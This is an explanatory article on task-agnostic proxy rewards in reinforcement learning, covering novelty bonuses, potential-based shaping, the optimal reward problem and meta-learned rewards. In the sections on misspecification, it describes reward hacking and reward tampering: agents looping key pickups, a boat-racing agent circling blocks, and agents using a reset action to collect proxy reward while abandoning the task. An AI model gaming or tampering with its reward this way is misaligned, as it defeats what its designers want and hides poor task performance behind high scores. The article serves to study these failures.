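# Task-agnostic proxy rewards: encoding a prior about useful behaviour without describing the task

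## What a task-agnostic proxy reward is

A task-agnostic proxy reward is a training signal that uses no information about which task the agent will have to do. When designers cannot write the task down, or do not know it yet, they can reward something they expect to help with most tasks. A robot might earn reward for reaching situations it has not met before, or for staying able to bring about many different outcomes. A language model might earn it for giving answers that agree with one another. Each choice of reward relies on an assumption about which behaviour tends to be useful, and that assumption can be wrong.

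The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. The program, or agent, acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. Learning consists of changing the policy so as to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards over time with later rewards counting for less:

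G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is usually slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 adds about 0.83 to the return if it arrives at the twentieth step and about 0.37 if it arrives at the hundredth, so reaching the same reward sooner gives a higher return.

Reinforcement learning does not specify where rewards come from. The task reward, also called the true or extrinsic reward, expresses what the designer wants done. A proxy reward is one the agent trains on instead of the task reward, or in addition to it.

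### The room with the key

In a small example, a wall with a locked door divides a grid of squares in two. The agent starts on one side, where a key lies on the floor, and the goal is a square on the other side. To succeed, the agent must pick up the key, open the door and walk to the goal. Researchers use this room as a standard test, described in Farama Foundation's *Door Key*. The agent sees a 7×7 patch of squares and can turn, step forward, pick things up and operate the door. An episode, meaning one attempt, ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time. The reward is 1 for success, less a deduction for the steps used, and 0 for failure. The deduction doesn't affect the argument, so we can ignore it and treat the task reward as 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else.

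This reward describes the task accurately but is hard to learn from. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, and every episode returns 0 until it happens to complete the whole sequence. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, trained 20 agents on the task reward alone in an 8×8 version of the room, for about two million steps each, and only 8 learned to solve it reliably.

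### Three rewards for the same room

To specify the sparse task reward, the designer only has to recognise success, and doesn't need to know where the key is or even that there is one. The reward encodes no prior about which behaviour is useful on the way to the goal, so learning can start only if the agent reaches the goal by chance often enough.

A task-specific proxy supplies the missing guidance. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) gives the agent a reward of 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.4 for unlocking the door and 1 for reaching the goal. It also adds 0.01 for each square the agent moves closer to the next of these targets and subtracts 0.01 for each square it moves further away. The agent therefore gets feedback on nearly every move. But the designer must know where the key, door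 and goal are and the order in which to visit them. The designer also assumes that the key and door lie on the way to the goal, and that getting closer is progress, which is false when there is a wall in between. If the goal were on the near side of the door, the agent would still get 0.6 for picking up the key and unlocking the door, though neither would help it reach the goal.

One task-agnostic proxy is a small reward for each new view. Metoyer counts a view as new when the agent has not yet seen that exact 7×7 patch during the episode. Computing this reward requires a memory of earlier views and a rule for when two views match, but no knowledge of keys, doors or goals. The designer assumes that whatever turns out to be worth doing lies beyond what the agent has already seen.

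In this room that is a decent bet, because the near side of the door offers a limited number of views and opening the door gives access to more. But if the agent can put the key down again, it can also collect new views without ever trying the door. It can carry the key around the first room, and each new place it puts the key down creates a new view.

When Metoyer added a novelty bonus with a weight of 0.001 to the task reward, 17 of 20 agents solved the 8×8 room, compared with 8 of 20 without the bonus. The size of the advantage is uncertain because an earlier calibration, with five agents per reward and half as much training, found no clear difference.

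The border between task-specific and task-agnostic rewards is not sharp. Metoyer also built rewards from four generic events: seeing a new view, picking up any object, dropping one, and opening or closing any door or box. None of these events refers to a particular key or door, but a designer who includes pickups and doors has already assumed that objects and doors matter. Metoyer also set the weights by searching for rewards that worked on two tasks, both of which involve a key and a door. "Task-agnostic" therefore describes the inputs to the computation, not how much the designer knew when choosing it.

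The term "intrinsic reward" also needs defining, because authors use it differently. Barto and Şimşek, in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, call problem-specific rewards extrinsic and rewards meant to help with a wide class of problems intrinsic. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, use "intrinsic" for any reward meant to improve learning, even one that depends on the task. Here it means, more narrowly, a proxy that depends on the agent's own experience or internal state, such as its surprise. The new-view reward is both intrinsic and task-agnostic, while the reward for this key and that door is neither.

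### Helping with a task, or replacing it

Designers put proxy rewards to two quite different uses. In one, the agent trains on a sum:

reward = task reward + β × proxy reward

The task reward stays in the sum, the proxy helps the agent find it, and the weight β sets how much the proxy counts relative to the task reward. With γ = 0.99, an agent standing next to the goal loses about 0.02 of return if it turns aside for one look at something new and then turns back. A bonus of 0.001 per new view is too small to make up for that loss, but with a bonus of 0.05 the agent does better to keep looking around for as long as new views last. Barto and Şimşek warned that using an intrinsic reward alongside the task reward effectively redefines the problem. One of their remedies is to make the intrinsic reward fade. In their simulated playroom, the agent earned reward for failing to predict changes in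 light and sound. As its predictions improved, the reward shrank and the agent moved on to something else.

In the other use, the proxy is the agent's whole objective, at least for a time. Barto and Şimşek describe a developmental phase with only intrinsic rewards, followed by a mature phase with only extrinsic ones. *InDRiVE* (2025) follows this pattern in simulated driving, training agents for 500,000 steps on an intrinsic reward alone and then for 10,000 steps on the task reward alone. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) describes the general form, in which the agent has a long phase of interaction without any reward function, then is given tasks as reward functions and has far fewer steps to solve them.

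Sometimes no second phase with a task reward follows. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) examines language models trained on intrinsic rewards instead of checked answers. This training makes a model more likely to give the answers it already favoured. That helps when the model's confident answers tend to be correct, but otherwise it entrenches errors, because the objective includes no task reward to correct them.

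Evidence about one use therefore transfers poorly to the other. In the room, an agent that gets a small bonus for new views on top of the task reward still has good reason to step onto the goal square once it has found it. If new views are its only source of reward, the agent has a reason to avoid the goal, because reaching it ends the episode and the agent can't collect any more views.

### What connects the proxy to the task

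A designer can misdescribe a task when writing a reward for it, for example by rewarding the agent for the wrong key or giving too large a reward for the right one. Zheng and colleagues note that even a minor mismatch in a hand-designed, task-dependent reward can have severe consequences. A task-agnostic proxy reward avoids this error because it doesn't describe the task, but its relevance to the task then rests entirely on the designer's assumption about which behaviour is useful.

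Suppose an agent could be given either of two tasks in the same room. In the first, it must reach the goal behind the door. In the second, it must bring the key back to its starting square and leave the door shut. The same behaviour earns the same new-view reward in both tasks, so the reward favours opening the door even in the second task, where the door should stay shut. Engineering the novelty measure more carefully cannot remove this conflict, because nothing in the measure's input distinguishes the two tasks.

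Anyone who calls a task-agnostic reward useful is thus making a claim about which tasks are likely. Formally, this claim is a prior over tasks, a probability distribution over task rewards before the task is known. Designers rely on such a prior, though few write it down. A proxy is good if the policy it produces earns a high task return on average over the prior. For example, rewarding an agent for new views makes sense if most tasks require reaching more of the environment, but it is a mistake if most tasks require leaving things alone.

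### Generalising across tasks, environments and learners

Omitting the task is attractive because the reward might then work in many places. "Many places" can mean at least three things, and success in one is weak evidence about the others.

Generalising across tasks means that the environment stays the same and the task reward changes. For example, the designer might want the agent to reach a different square in the same room. The designer can reuse a new-view reward without editing it, but would have to give the reward that St-Arnaud and colleagues use at least a new goal position, and perhaps a new list of targets.

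When a reward has to generalise across environments, the layout or rules of the world change too. Metoyer selected a reward defined over the four generic events on two tasks, including the 8×8 key-and-door room, and then used it on a third task with several doors. It beat both the task reward alone and the novelty bonus, but only 4 of 20 agents solved the new task reliably. With a different reward, which Metoyer wired by hand to respond to that task's key and locked door, all 20 agents solved it. The comparison suggests how much knowledge of the task can help, but it isn't conclusive because the two rewards also differed in how often an agent could earn them for a door.

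A reward generalises across learners if it stays useful when the agent changes. Zheng and colleagues trained a reward function over many simulated lifetimes and then gave it to new agents that started from scratch. It still helped agents whose movement controls were reversed, agents with four extra diagonal moves, and agents that used a different learning algorithm. Policies carried over from earlier training did badly under reversed controls, because a policy captures how to act with a particular set of actions, while a reward on changes of state captures what to do. New-view rewards also generalise across learners. The reward for this key and that door should too, although it fits only one task.

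### Misspecification, reward hacking and reward tampering

A reward function is misspecified when the behaviour it rewards differs from what the designer wants. For example, the designer of the key bonus might mean to reward only the first pickup but give 0.2 for every one. By this definition, a task-agnostic reward is misspecified for almost any task, because it rewards something other than the task. Whether this does harm depends on what the agent does to earn the reward.

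Reward hacking is gaining proxy reward in a way that lowers the task reward. An agent that lifts and drops the key fifty times without ever opening the door collects 10 from the faulty bonus, whereas the two subgoals and the goal together give only 1.6. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a real case from a boat-racing game. The agent earned extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track, and it learned to circle through the same blocks instead of finishing the race. Definitions of hacking vary somewhat. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) counts an output as hacking whenever its misspecified reward exceeds its true reward, while formal theories compare the returns of whole policies.

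Reward tampering is changing the reward's computation or its inputs instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Metoyer's generic-event reward is an example. It keeps four internal "needs", one for each event, and rewards the agent when an event reduces a need. Metoyer then gave the agents an action that set every need to zero without penalty. Using it at the start of an episode gave the agent almost all the available reward and left none for the first pickup or the first opened door. The agents' average proxy return rose slightly, from 0.592 to 0.637, close to its ceiling of 0.640, but the number of agents that solved the room fell from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20. Metoyer's earlier paper, *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), had found the same kind of failure with a hand-designed reward, even though solving the task was still the best policy under that reward. In that study, a modest penalty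 on the reset action was enough to get the agents solving the task again.

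## Adding a proxy without changing which policy is best

The faulty key bonus fails because the agent can earn it again and again. Suppose γ is 0.9, every pickup pays 1 and episodes have no time limit. An agent standing next to the key can pick it up on the first step, drop it on the second, pick it up again on the third, and carry on like this for ever. The pickups are worth

1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3

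The agent receives the goal reward of 1 only once, and discounting reduces it. Even with one pickup on the way, the total reward for solving the room is less than 2, so the best policy under this reward never opens the door.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes two cases of this mistake from the late 1990s. A bicycle-riding agent rewarded for moving towards a goal learned to ride in small circles, and a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

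### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a form of bonus that rules out such loops. The designer chooses a potential Φ (phi), a function that gives each state a score. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the task reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the room, let Φ be 1 while the agent carries the key and 0 otherwise. Picking up the key now earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Dropping it on the next step earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is discounted to −0.9. The two cancel, so the loop earns a total of 0 however often the agent repeats it. Holding the key forever also earns a total of 0, because each step after the pickup earns 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1, and the discounted sum of these penalties is −0.9, which cancels the 0.9 from the pickup.

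The same cancellation happens for any potential and any path. Along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. Every later potential cancels in the same way, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If Φ is bounded and the task never ends, the first term shrinks to zero. Every policy's return from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies does not change.

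Potential-based shaping protects the task because the proxy's total is the same whatever the agent does. A ceiling on that total would not be enough. Metoyer's reward for satisfying needs had a ceiling, and agents still abandoned the room to reach it by resetting the needs.

The γ in the formula matters too. St-Arnaud and colleagues leave it out of their distance reward of 0.01 per square, so with γ = 0.99, a step closer followed by a step back earns a net discounted reward of 0.0001. This is negligible compared with the reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

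Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If the designer can assume nothing about the task reward or about how the environment responds to actions, no other bonus on state transitions is safe. For any such bonus, there is some environment in which adding it changes which policy is best. (Multiplying the task reward by a positive number is harmless, but adds no guidance.)

As the pickup bonus shows, making a bonus small doesn't solve the problem in general. At 0.01 per pickup, the loop is worth about 0.05. If the agent can reach the goal on its tenth step, the goal is worth about 0.39, so going to the goal is better than looping. In a larger room where the agent can't reach the goal before the fortieth step, the goal is worth less than 0.02, and looping forever is better again. A designer can choose a safe weight only if they know the size of the room, so this approach doesn't work for a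 reward meant for unknown rooms. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) points out that people sometimes read too much into the converse. It doesn't make every other bonus harmful, and with further assumptions about the environment or the bonus, other forms can be safe.

### The potential as a starting guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows how this kind of shaping affects Q-learning, a method in which the agent keeps a table of Q-values. Each Q-value estimates the return from taking a certain action in a certain state. After each action, the agent moves the Q-value for that state and action part of the way towards the reward it received plus γ times the highest Q-value for the next state.

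Two such learners make identical corrections from the same experience if one receives the bonus F and starts with a table of zeros, while the other receives only the task reward and starts with the value Φ(s) for every action in state s. The second learner's estimate for the next state is higher by Φ(s′), which adds γΦ(s′) to the correction, and its estimate for the current state is higher by Φ(s), which subtracts Φ(s). Together these changes equal the bonus F, so the second table always exceeds the first by Φ(s). This excess is the same for all actions in a state, so the usual rules for choosing actions, which depend on differences between Q-values, give the same action probabilities for both tables.

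So Φ is a prior in the sense of an initial guess about how valuable each state is, not a probability distribution over tasks. With the key potential, the second learner starts with an estimate of 1 for every action it can take while carrying the key. If the goal is ten steps away, enough experience brings the estimate for the best action down to 0.39, and it would reach the same value with a different Φ. The exact equivalence holds when the estimates are stored in a table and the potential is fixed. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming it for neural networks, where correcting one estimate also changes others.

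Wiewiora notes that if the initial values are guessed too low, the time an agent needs to first find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With optimistic values in a deterministic environment, it grows only polynomially.

### Conditions and costs

In most practical tasks, episodes end, so the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) doesn't vanish. Suppose a second exit on the near side of the door also gives a reward of 1. The agent can reach it on its fifth step, or on its seventh if it fetches the key first. The direct route has the higher task return, 0.66 against 0.53. But if the potential is still 1 when the agent leaves with the key, the detour gains another 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48, which raises its return to 1.01 and makes it the better route. The usual remedy is to set Φ to 0 in every final state, so that the last step cancels the potential gained earlier. Müller and Kudenko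 (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, add that Φ must also be 0 when a time limit cuts an episode short.

Some researchers break this condition deliberately. With a potential of 0 at the end, all episodes that miss the goal have the same return, so the agent can't tell from the returns which came closer. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) leaves the final potentials in place to give the agent a lasting incentive to reach promising states, but this loses the guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

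Potential-based shaping also needs a task reward. Without one, every policy gets the same return, so shaping can't be used when the proxy is the agent's whole objective. Even when there is a task reward, the designer may want the proxy to change which policy is best. *IncentRL* (2026) distinguishes preferences meant as guidance from preferences meant as a further requirement. For example, if an agent should reach the goal and also avoid noise, a potential-based penalty for noise would cancel out and leave the noisy route as good as before.

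Any bounded potential leaves the best policy unchanged, even one that a designer computes without knowing the task, but finding one that helps the agent learn is harder. Ng and colleagues suggested using the best achievable return from each state. Under that potential, the best action in each state earns a total reward of 0 and every worse action earns less, so the agent can tell good actions from bad ones immediately. But a designer who knows these returns has already solved the task. In *Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning*, Durugkar, Tec and colleagues have the agent learn a potential related to the number of steps to the goal, which, unlike distance on a map, takes account of walls. Their method still has to give the agent the goal at the start of each episode. More recently, *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) has also used a learned potential, based on a model of progress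 in robot manipulation, and *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) has used one based on a score for a language model's reasoning.

Even a perfect potential may not speed up learning. Müller and Kudenko tested Q-learning agents on a 25×25 grid, where the task was to get from one corner to the opposite one, and used the best achievable returns as the potential. When all Q-values started at 1 or at −1, the agents had not converged after 100,000 steps. With a starting value of 1, every action turns out worse than its initial estimate, so the agent has to try them all. With a starting value of −1, the first poor action the agent tries can look better than good ones it hasn't tried. Starting at 0 worked much better, and starting at 0.01 worked better still.

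How much a shaping bonus helps also depends on the learning algorithm. Many agents train with PPO, which adjusts the policy directly and usually judges an action by the rewards over several following steps. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) observes that the intermediate shaping terms then cancel before they can affect learning. This cancellation keeps the bonus from changing which policy is best, but it can also remove the guidance the bonus was meant to provide.

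### Making intrinsic rewards safe

The original theorem covers potentials that depend only on the current state. Novelty bonuses don't fit, because what counts as new depends on what the agent has already seen. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found a simple conversion for episodic tasks. The agent receives its intrinsic reward as usual until the last step, when it loses everything it has collected, scaled up to undo the discounting. This deduction cancels any bonuses still to come, and the agent can no longer change those it has already received. The current action therefore has no effect on the intrinsic total.

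The proof only works if the bonus doesn't depend on what the agent does later. Most novelty bonuses meet this condition, but empowerment, which rewards an agent for how much its actions can influence its future observations, generally doesn't.

Forbes and colleagues tested the conversion in the 8×8 key-and-door room. The bonus was α divided by the number of times the agent had been in the same situation during the episode, where a situation meant its position and whether it held the key. Including the key already gives a hint about the task, since someone had to decide that holding it matters. The table gives the training steps each agent needed before its performance settled. For the converted bonus, it uses a version that also subtracts the average bonus at each step.

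| Setting | Converted bonus | Ordinary bonus | No bonus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | 1.67 million | 1.46 million | 2.95 million |
| α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | 1.67 million | 2.88 million | did not converge |
| α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 | 1.26 million | 6.07 million | did not converge |

With the two larger bonuses, the conversion made learning faster and shortened the final routes to about 51 or 52 steps, compared with 60 to 62 for the ordinary version. With the smallest bonus, which seldom changed the best policy, the ordinary version learned faster. Forbes and colleagues suggest that the converted agent may learn that the bonus is worthless in the long run before it has solved the room. They report variation between 16 parallel processes, not between separately trained agents, so the exact gaps may be unreliable.

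Without subtracting the average, the agent never learned to solve the room in the two settings with larger bonuses, even though the theorem also covers this version. The agent collects small positive rewards throughout the episode and a large penalty at the end, so it can learn to treat states near the end as bad, including those near the goal.

The end-of-episode deduction also grows quickly with the length of the episode. With γ = 0.9, cancelling a bonus of 0.1 from the first step requires a penalty of about 0.26 on the tenth step, but about 130 million on the two-hundredth. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues generalised the method so that the deduction can come sooner, for example a fixed number of steps after each bonus, although a deduction in the same step would cancel the bonus completely.

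Long episodes were indeed a problem in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which agents rarely find any task reward without an exploration bonus. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, found that agents with the end-of-episode deduction never scored. Of the delays they tried, a deduction after one step worked best, but it still did worse than the ordinary novelty bonus. They also tried fading the bonus to zero by the middle of training, an approach similar to one Barto and Şimşek had proposed. These agents did well at first, then got worse as the bonus disappeared and never recovered.

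The new method lets the total intrinsic reward differ between policies. The agent estimates its future task and intrinsic rewards separately. The method lowers the bonus when it would make an action that is worse for the task look attractive, and raises it when a good action would otherwise look too poor. In all other cases the agent keeps its bonus, even late in training. All versions of the method beat the earlier conversions, and one also beat the ordinary novelty bonus by a statistically significant margin over 20 runs each.

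That version applies no correction at the start of training and phases it in gradually, because the agent's early estimates of task reward are poor. The novelty bonus can therefore still distract the agent from the task for much of training. The guarantee applies to the agent's final policy and assumes that the estimates have become accurate by then.

*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) instead defines the potential over the agent's history, including what it has learned. Bahrpeyma summarises the result for potentials that only increase during training and have an upper limit, such as a measure of how much of the room the agent has ever seen. Once little remains to discover, the potential can barely rise, so the best policy under the combined reward gets arbitrarily close to the best task return. A bonus for views that are new within the current episode doesn't qualify, because its count resets each episode.

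## Choosing one reward for many environments

Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but an agent may never find that policy. Most of Metoyer's agents that trained on the task reward alone failed to find it. A designer can instead train an agent on each candidate reward, measure how well each agent does the task, and keep the reward whose agent does best.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, state this as the optimal reward problem:

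r* = arg max over r in R of E_M [ E_h [ F(h) ] ]

R is the set of candidate rewards. M is an environment drawn from a distribution P, and h is everything that happens during the agent's lifetime in M as it learns from reward r. F is the designer's own measure of success, such as the number of times the agent reached the goal. Each E is an average over environments and the chance events of a lifetime. The learning algorithm stays fixed and only the reward varies. If R includes the task reward, the selected reward can't score lower than the task reward.

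The answer depends on the learner, on the candidates and on P, and changing any of them can change which reward wins.

### A reward for opening boxes

In one of the experiments by Singh and colleagues, a 6×6 grid is divided into four rooms, and two of the grid's four corners contain a box. The boxes' locations differ between agents but stay fixed throughout each agent's life. A closed box contains food, and once the agent opens it, it has one step to eat before the food escapes. F counts meals. The candidates were 54,000 rewards, each a list of numbers that set what the agent receives when it is hungry or full and the boxes are open, closed or half-open. The agents used Q-learning.

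In one version, the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent does then can raise F. The best reward was 0.5 or 0.3 after a meal, −0.01 when the agent was hungry and had just opened a box, and −0.05 the rest of the time. A hungry agent therefore earned 0.04 more for opening a box than for doing anything else. Agents with this reward spent the empty half of their lives opening boxes and learning the way between them, so they were ready when the food arrived.

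Some rewards led agents to keep both boxes open even more often than the winning reward did, but those agents did not take the time to eat. The winning reward contains no information about where the boxes are. It encodes what all the arrangements have in common, which is that opening boxes comes before eating, and each agent learns the locations for itself.

### Why a limited learner can gain from a different reward

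A limited agent can sometimes get more food when it is rewarded for something other than food. Let V be the highest average score that any way of behaving could achieve. No other reward can improve on F for an unlimited agent, because an unlimited agent rewarded according to F already reaches V. A limited agent rewarded according to F falls short of V, so a different reward could bring it closer.

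Besides having a fast computer, an "unlimited" agent must know how likely each environment is and plan its exploration accordingly. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) presents the claim about unlimited agents as a conjecture. The claim follows almost immediately if the designer can choose from every possible mapping from experience to action, because the best mapping is then available without changing the reward.

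They tested the idea in a grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor. The agent can see the worm, but it plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. The candidate reward functions combined a reward for eating with a recency bonus of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. The bonus is 0 if the agent took that action in that state one step ago, and 0.9 if it last did so ten steps ago.

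An agent that plans zero steps ahead acts at random whatever the reward, so the bonus made no difference. With eight steps or more, the agent can always foresee its next meal, and no bonus helped. At depths in between, an agent too far from the worm can't foresee any food, so it has no reason to prefer one direction. With the bonus, it explores the corridors systematically, and at some planning depths this helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

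The gain can be very large. Singh and colleagues used the same corridors but hid the worm until the agent stood on its square. This agent can plan any number of steps ahead, but its model treats its current observation as the full state of the world, so it expects food wherever it has found food before, even just after eating it. The table shows the average number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

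| Reward | Worms eaten |
|---|---:|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None (the agent acts at random) | 60.5 |
| Best mix of eating and recency | 408.7 |

The best mix weighted recency at 0.989 and eating at only 0.147. In Sorg and colleagues' longer runs of the same problem, agents with this mix ate 0.075 worms per step, while an agent that remembered which corridors it had checked ate 0.115. The reward made up for much, but not all, of the missing memory. Potential-based shaping couldn't have done this, because it would have left the best plan under the agent's mistaken model unchanged.

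A reward that compensates for a weakness in the agent can carry over to any environment that exposes the same weakness. Sorg and colleagues built one grid with a dark room in which the agent can't tell two squares apart, and another with a fan that blows the agent away from the worm it is meant to eat. In both, the agent's model can't represent what happens at the dark room or the fan, and an agent rewarded only for eating keeps trying to go through. A penalty for being where the model predicts badly, plus a bonus for actions the agent has seldom tried, makes the agent take the longer way round. When the weights on the penalty and bonus were tuned in the dark-room grid, agents in the windy grid ate 0.078 worms per step, compared with 0.081 when the weights were tuned in the windy grid and 0.034 when agents were rewarded only for eating.

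Here the reward transfers between environments for a single learner. An agent with a better model would not need the penalty and might perform worse with it. As learners improve, a proxy reward can help them less.

### Evolution as a selector of rewards

Singh and colleagues also apply the formula to animals. F stands for reproductive success, P for the environments in which a species evolved, and r for the rewards an animal is born with. Psychologists had long known that hungry rats will sometimes explore a new space rather than eat, and will cross an electrified grid to do so. Monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window. Learned associations with food probably don't explain this behaviour, since children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring is useful. The evolutionary explanation is that exploring helped in so many environments that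 evolution made it rewarding in itself.

Barto, Singh and Lewis conclude in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in how directly the rewarded behaviour leads to reproductive success. Eating leads to it more directly than play does, but on this view the rewards for both are proxies for it.

Singh and colleagues cite Samuelson and Swinkels's explanation of why evolution didn't reward animals only for having descendants. The explanation has the same form as the argument about limited planners. An agent that fully understood how the world works would do best with descendants as its only goal, but an agent without that understanding does better if it also wants food and sex for their own sake.

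The simulations show that selection can favour rewards for play and exploration, but not that it did so in animals. The researchers also chose which features a reward could depend on, such as open boxes or recency, and the search set only the numerical values.

### Learning a reward over many lifetimes

Trying every candidate reward is practical only when there are few of them. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis replaced exhaustive search with a method that gradually adjusts the reward using experience from the agent's own lifetime. Zheng and colleagues later extended gradient methods to rewards computed by a neural network that takes the agent's entire history as input, including earlier episodes.

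Their training process runs through many simulated lifetimes. Each starts with a random policy and a newly drawn task. The agent learns only from the network's reward, while the designer's side of the process keeps track of the task reward. The method then estimates how a small change in the network's parameters η would have changed the task return J:

∇_η J = E[ G · ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s) · ∇_η θ ]

θ stands for the parameters of the policy π, and G is the task return over the rest of the lifetime. The middle factor describes how the policy's parameters affect the probability of the action a taken in state s. The last factor describes how the reward's parameters affect the policy's parameters through learning. If a high return followed the action, the update changes the reward so that training on it would have made the agent take that action more often. Researchers call this gradient a meta-gradient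 because it is a gradient through the learning process. A lifetime can contain thousands of policy updates, so Zheng and colleagues followed the reward's effect through a limited number of them and used a learned estimate for the return after that.

One of their test environments resembles the room with the key. The agent has to fetch a key and then open one of three boxes, whose values change from one lifetime to the next. Agents trained on the task reward never learned to open a box. New agents trained on the learned reward explored almost as well as a hand-designed strategy, because the learned reward favoured picking up the key, which the agent needed in every lifetime.

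In another environment, the agent had to find an invisible goal that stayed in the same place for the whole lifetime. The learned reward favoured unvisited squares until the agent found the goal, then favoured going straight back to it. Ordinary novelty and curiosity bonuses kept drawing the agent away from the goal even after it had been found. Ending exploration at that point worked because each lifetime had exactly one goal.

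This reward is not strictly task-agnostic. The network receives the agent's past task rewards as input, and its parameters contain facts about the training tasks, such as the need for a key. If a later lifetime had a second, more valuable goal, the same reward would presumably discourage the agent from looking for it.

The tests with reversed controls, extra moves and a different learning algorithm changed the learner and the effects of its actions, but kept the same objects with the same range of values. When the controls also stayed the same, the learned reward did worse than RL², which trains one policy with a memory across many lifetimes, because an agent that receives only a reward rather than a policy has to start from random behaviour. The learned reward did better than MAML, which trains a starting policy that can adapt to a new task after a few updates.

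### Searching for programs

In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) searched for short programs instead of network parameters. One part of each program computes an intrinsic reward from the last state, the action and the next state. Another part combines this with the task reward and the share of the agent's lifetime that has passed. A program can use up to seven building blocks, including neural networks, memory buffers and nearest-neighbour lookups. The blocks adapt to the kind of data they receive, so the same program can run on images in one environment and on a robot's joint angles in another. Trained network weights would not normally transfer between such different inputs.

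Testing tens of thousands of programs in the most demanding environments would have taken decades of computing time. Alet and colleagues therefore tried programs first in environments that needed less computation and dropped those that did badly. They also predicted each program's score from how often it used each building block. The predictions correlated with the real scores at only 0.54, but this was enough to find most of the top programs after searching half the space. The best two programs were new, and they matched or beat published curiosity methods in environments as different as grid navigation, landing a simulated spacecraft and controlling a four-legged robot.

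This shortcut also narrows what the search can find, because it discards a program that fails in easy environments even if the program helps in hard ones. Alet and colleagues accept this limitation because they wanted programs that work everywhere.

These studies are several years old, and two successors from 2025 focus on learning the update rule, which determines how experience changes the agent, rather than the reward. Metoyer describes a *Nature* paper in which Oh and colleagues discovered such a rule from a population of agents in many environments. The rule outperformed existing rules on Atari games and several algorithms on benchmarks not used to discover it. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) includes a demanding test of transfer, with training only in random gridworlds and evaluation only in ten other environments. This work provides only indirect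 evidence about rewards, since an agent with a good update rule still needs a reward to learn from.

### A searched reward on a new task

A more direct test is the search, run in October 2026, that produced Metoyer's generic-event reward. Each of the four events (a new view, a pickup, a drop, and a change to a door or box) has an internal need h between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.5. Three numbers describe each need, which makes twelve parameters in all. The refill rate g says how fast the need grows, the relief s says how much one event reduces it, and the weight w says how much it counts:

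h′ = h + g − s × (1 if the event happened, otherwise 0), kept between 0 and 1

reward = Σ w h² − Σ w h′²

For example, the reward that Metoyer finally selected gives pickups a weight of 0.632, a relief of 0.633 and no refill. The first pickup in an episode takes the need from 0.5 to 0 and gives a reward of 0.632 × 0.25 ≈ 0.16. Later pickups give no reward, so the agent can't gain more by repeatedly lifting and dropping the key.

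Metoyer compared random search with CMA-ES, which drew candidates in batches of ten and shifted its sampling towards those that had scored well. Each method tried 120 candidates. With each candidate, Metoyer trained three agents in the 8×8 key-and-door room and three in UnlockPickup, where the agent has to unlock a door and pick up a box. Metoyer then trained ten new agents per task with each of the three best candidates from each method. This took 1,560 training runs in total.

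The score was the agents' average success rate over all of training, which Metoyer calls the area under the training curve. It therefore counted both how fast the agents learned and how well they performed by the end. The score was noisy. When Metoyer retrained the finalists with new random seeds, the scores of the three from CMA-ES fell by 0.10 to 0.18, while those of the three from random search rose by 0.02 to 0.11. The highest of many noisy scores tend to be partly due to luck, which would explain the drops but not the rises. Differences between the sets of seeds may also have contributed.

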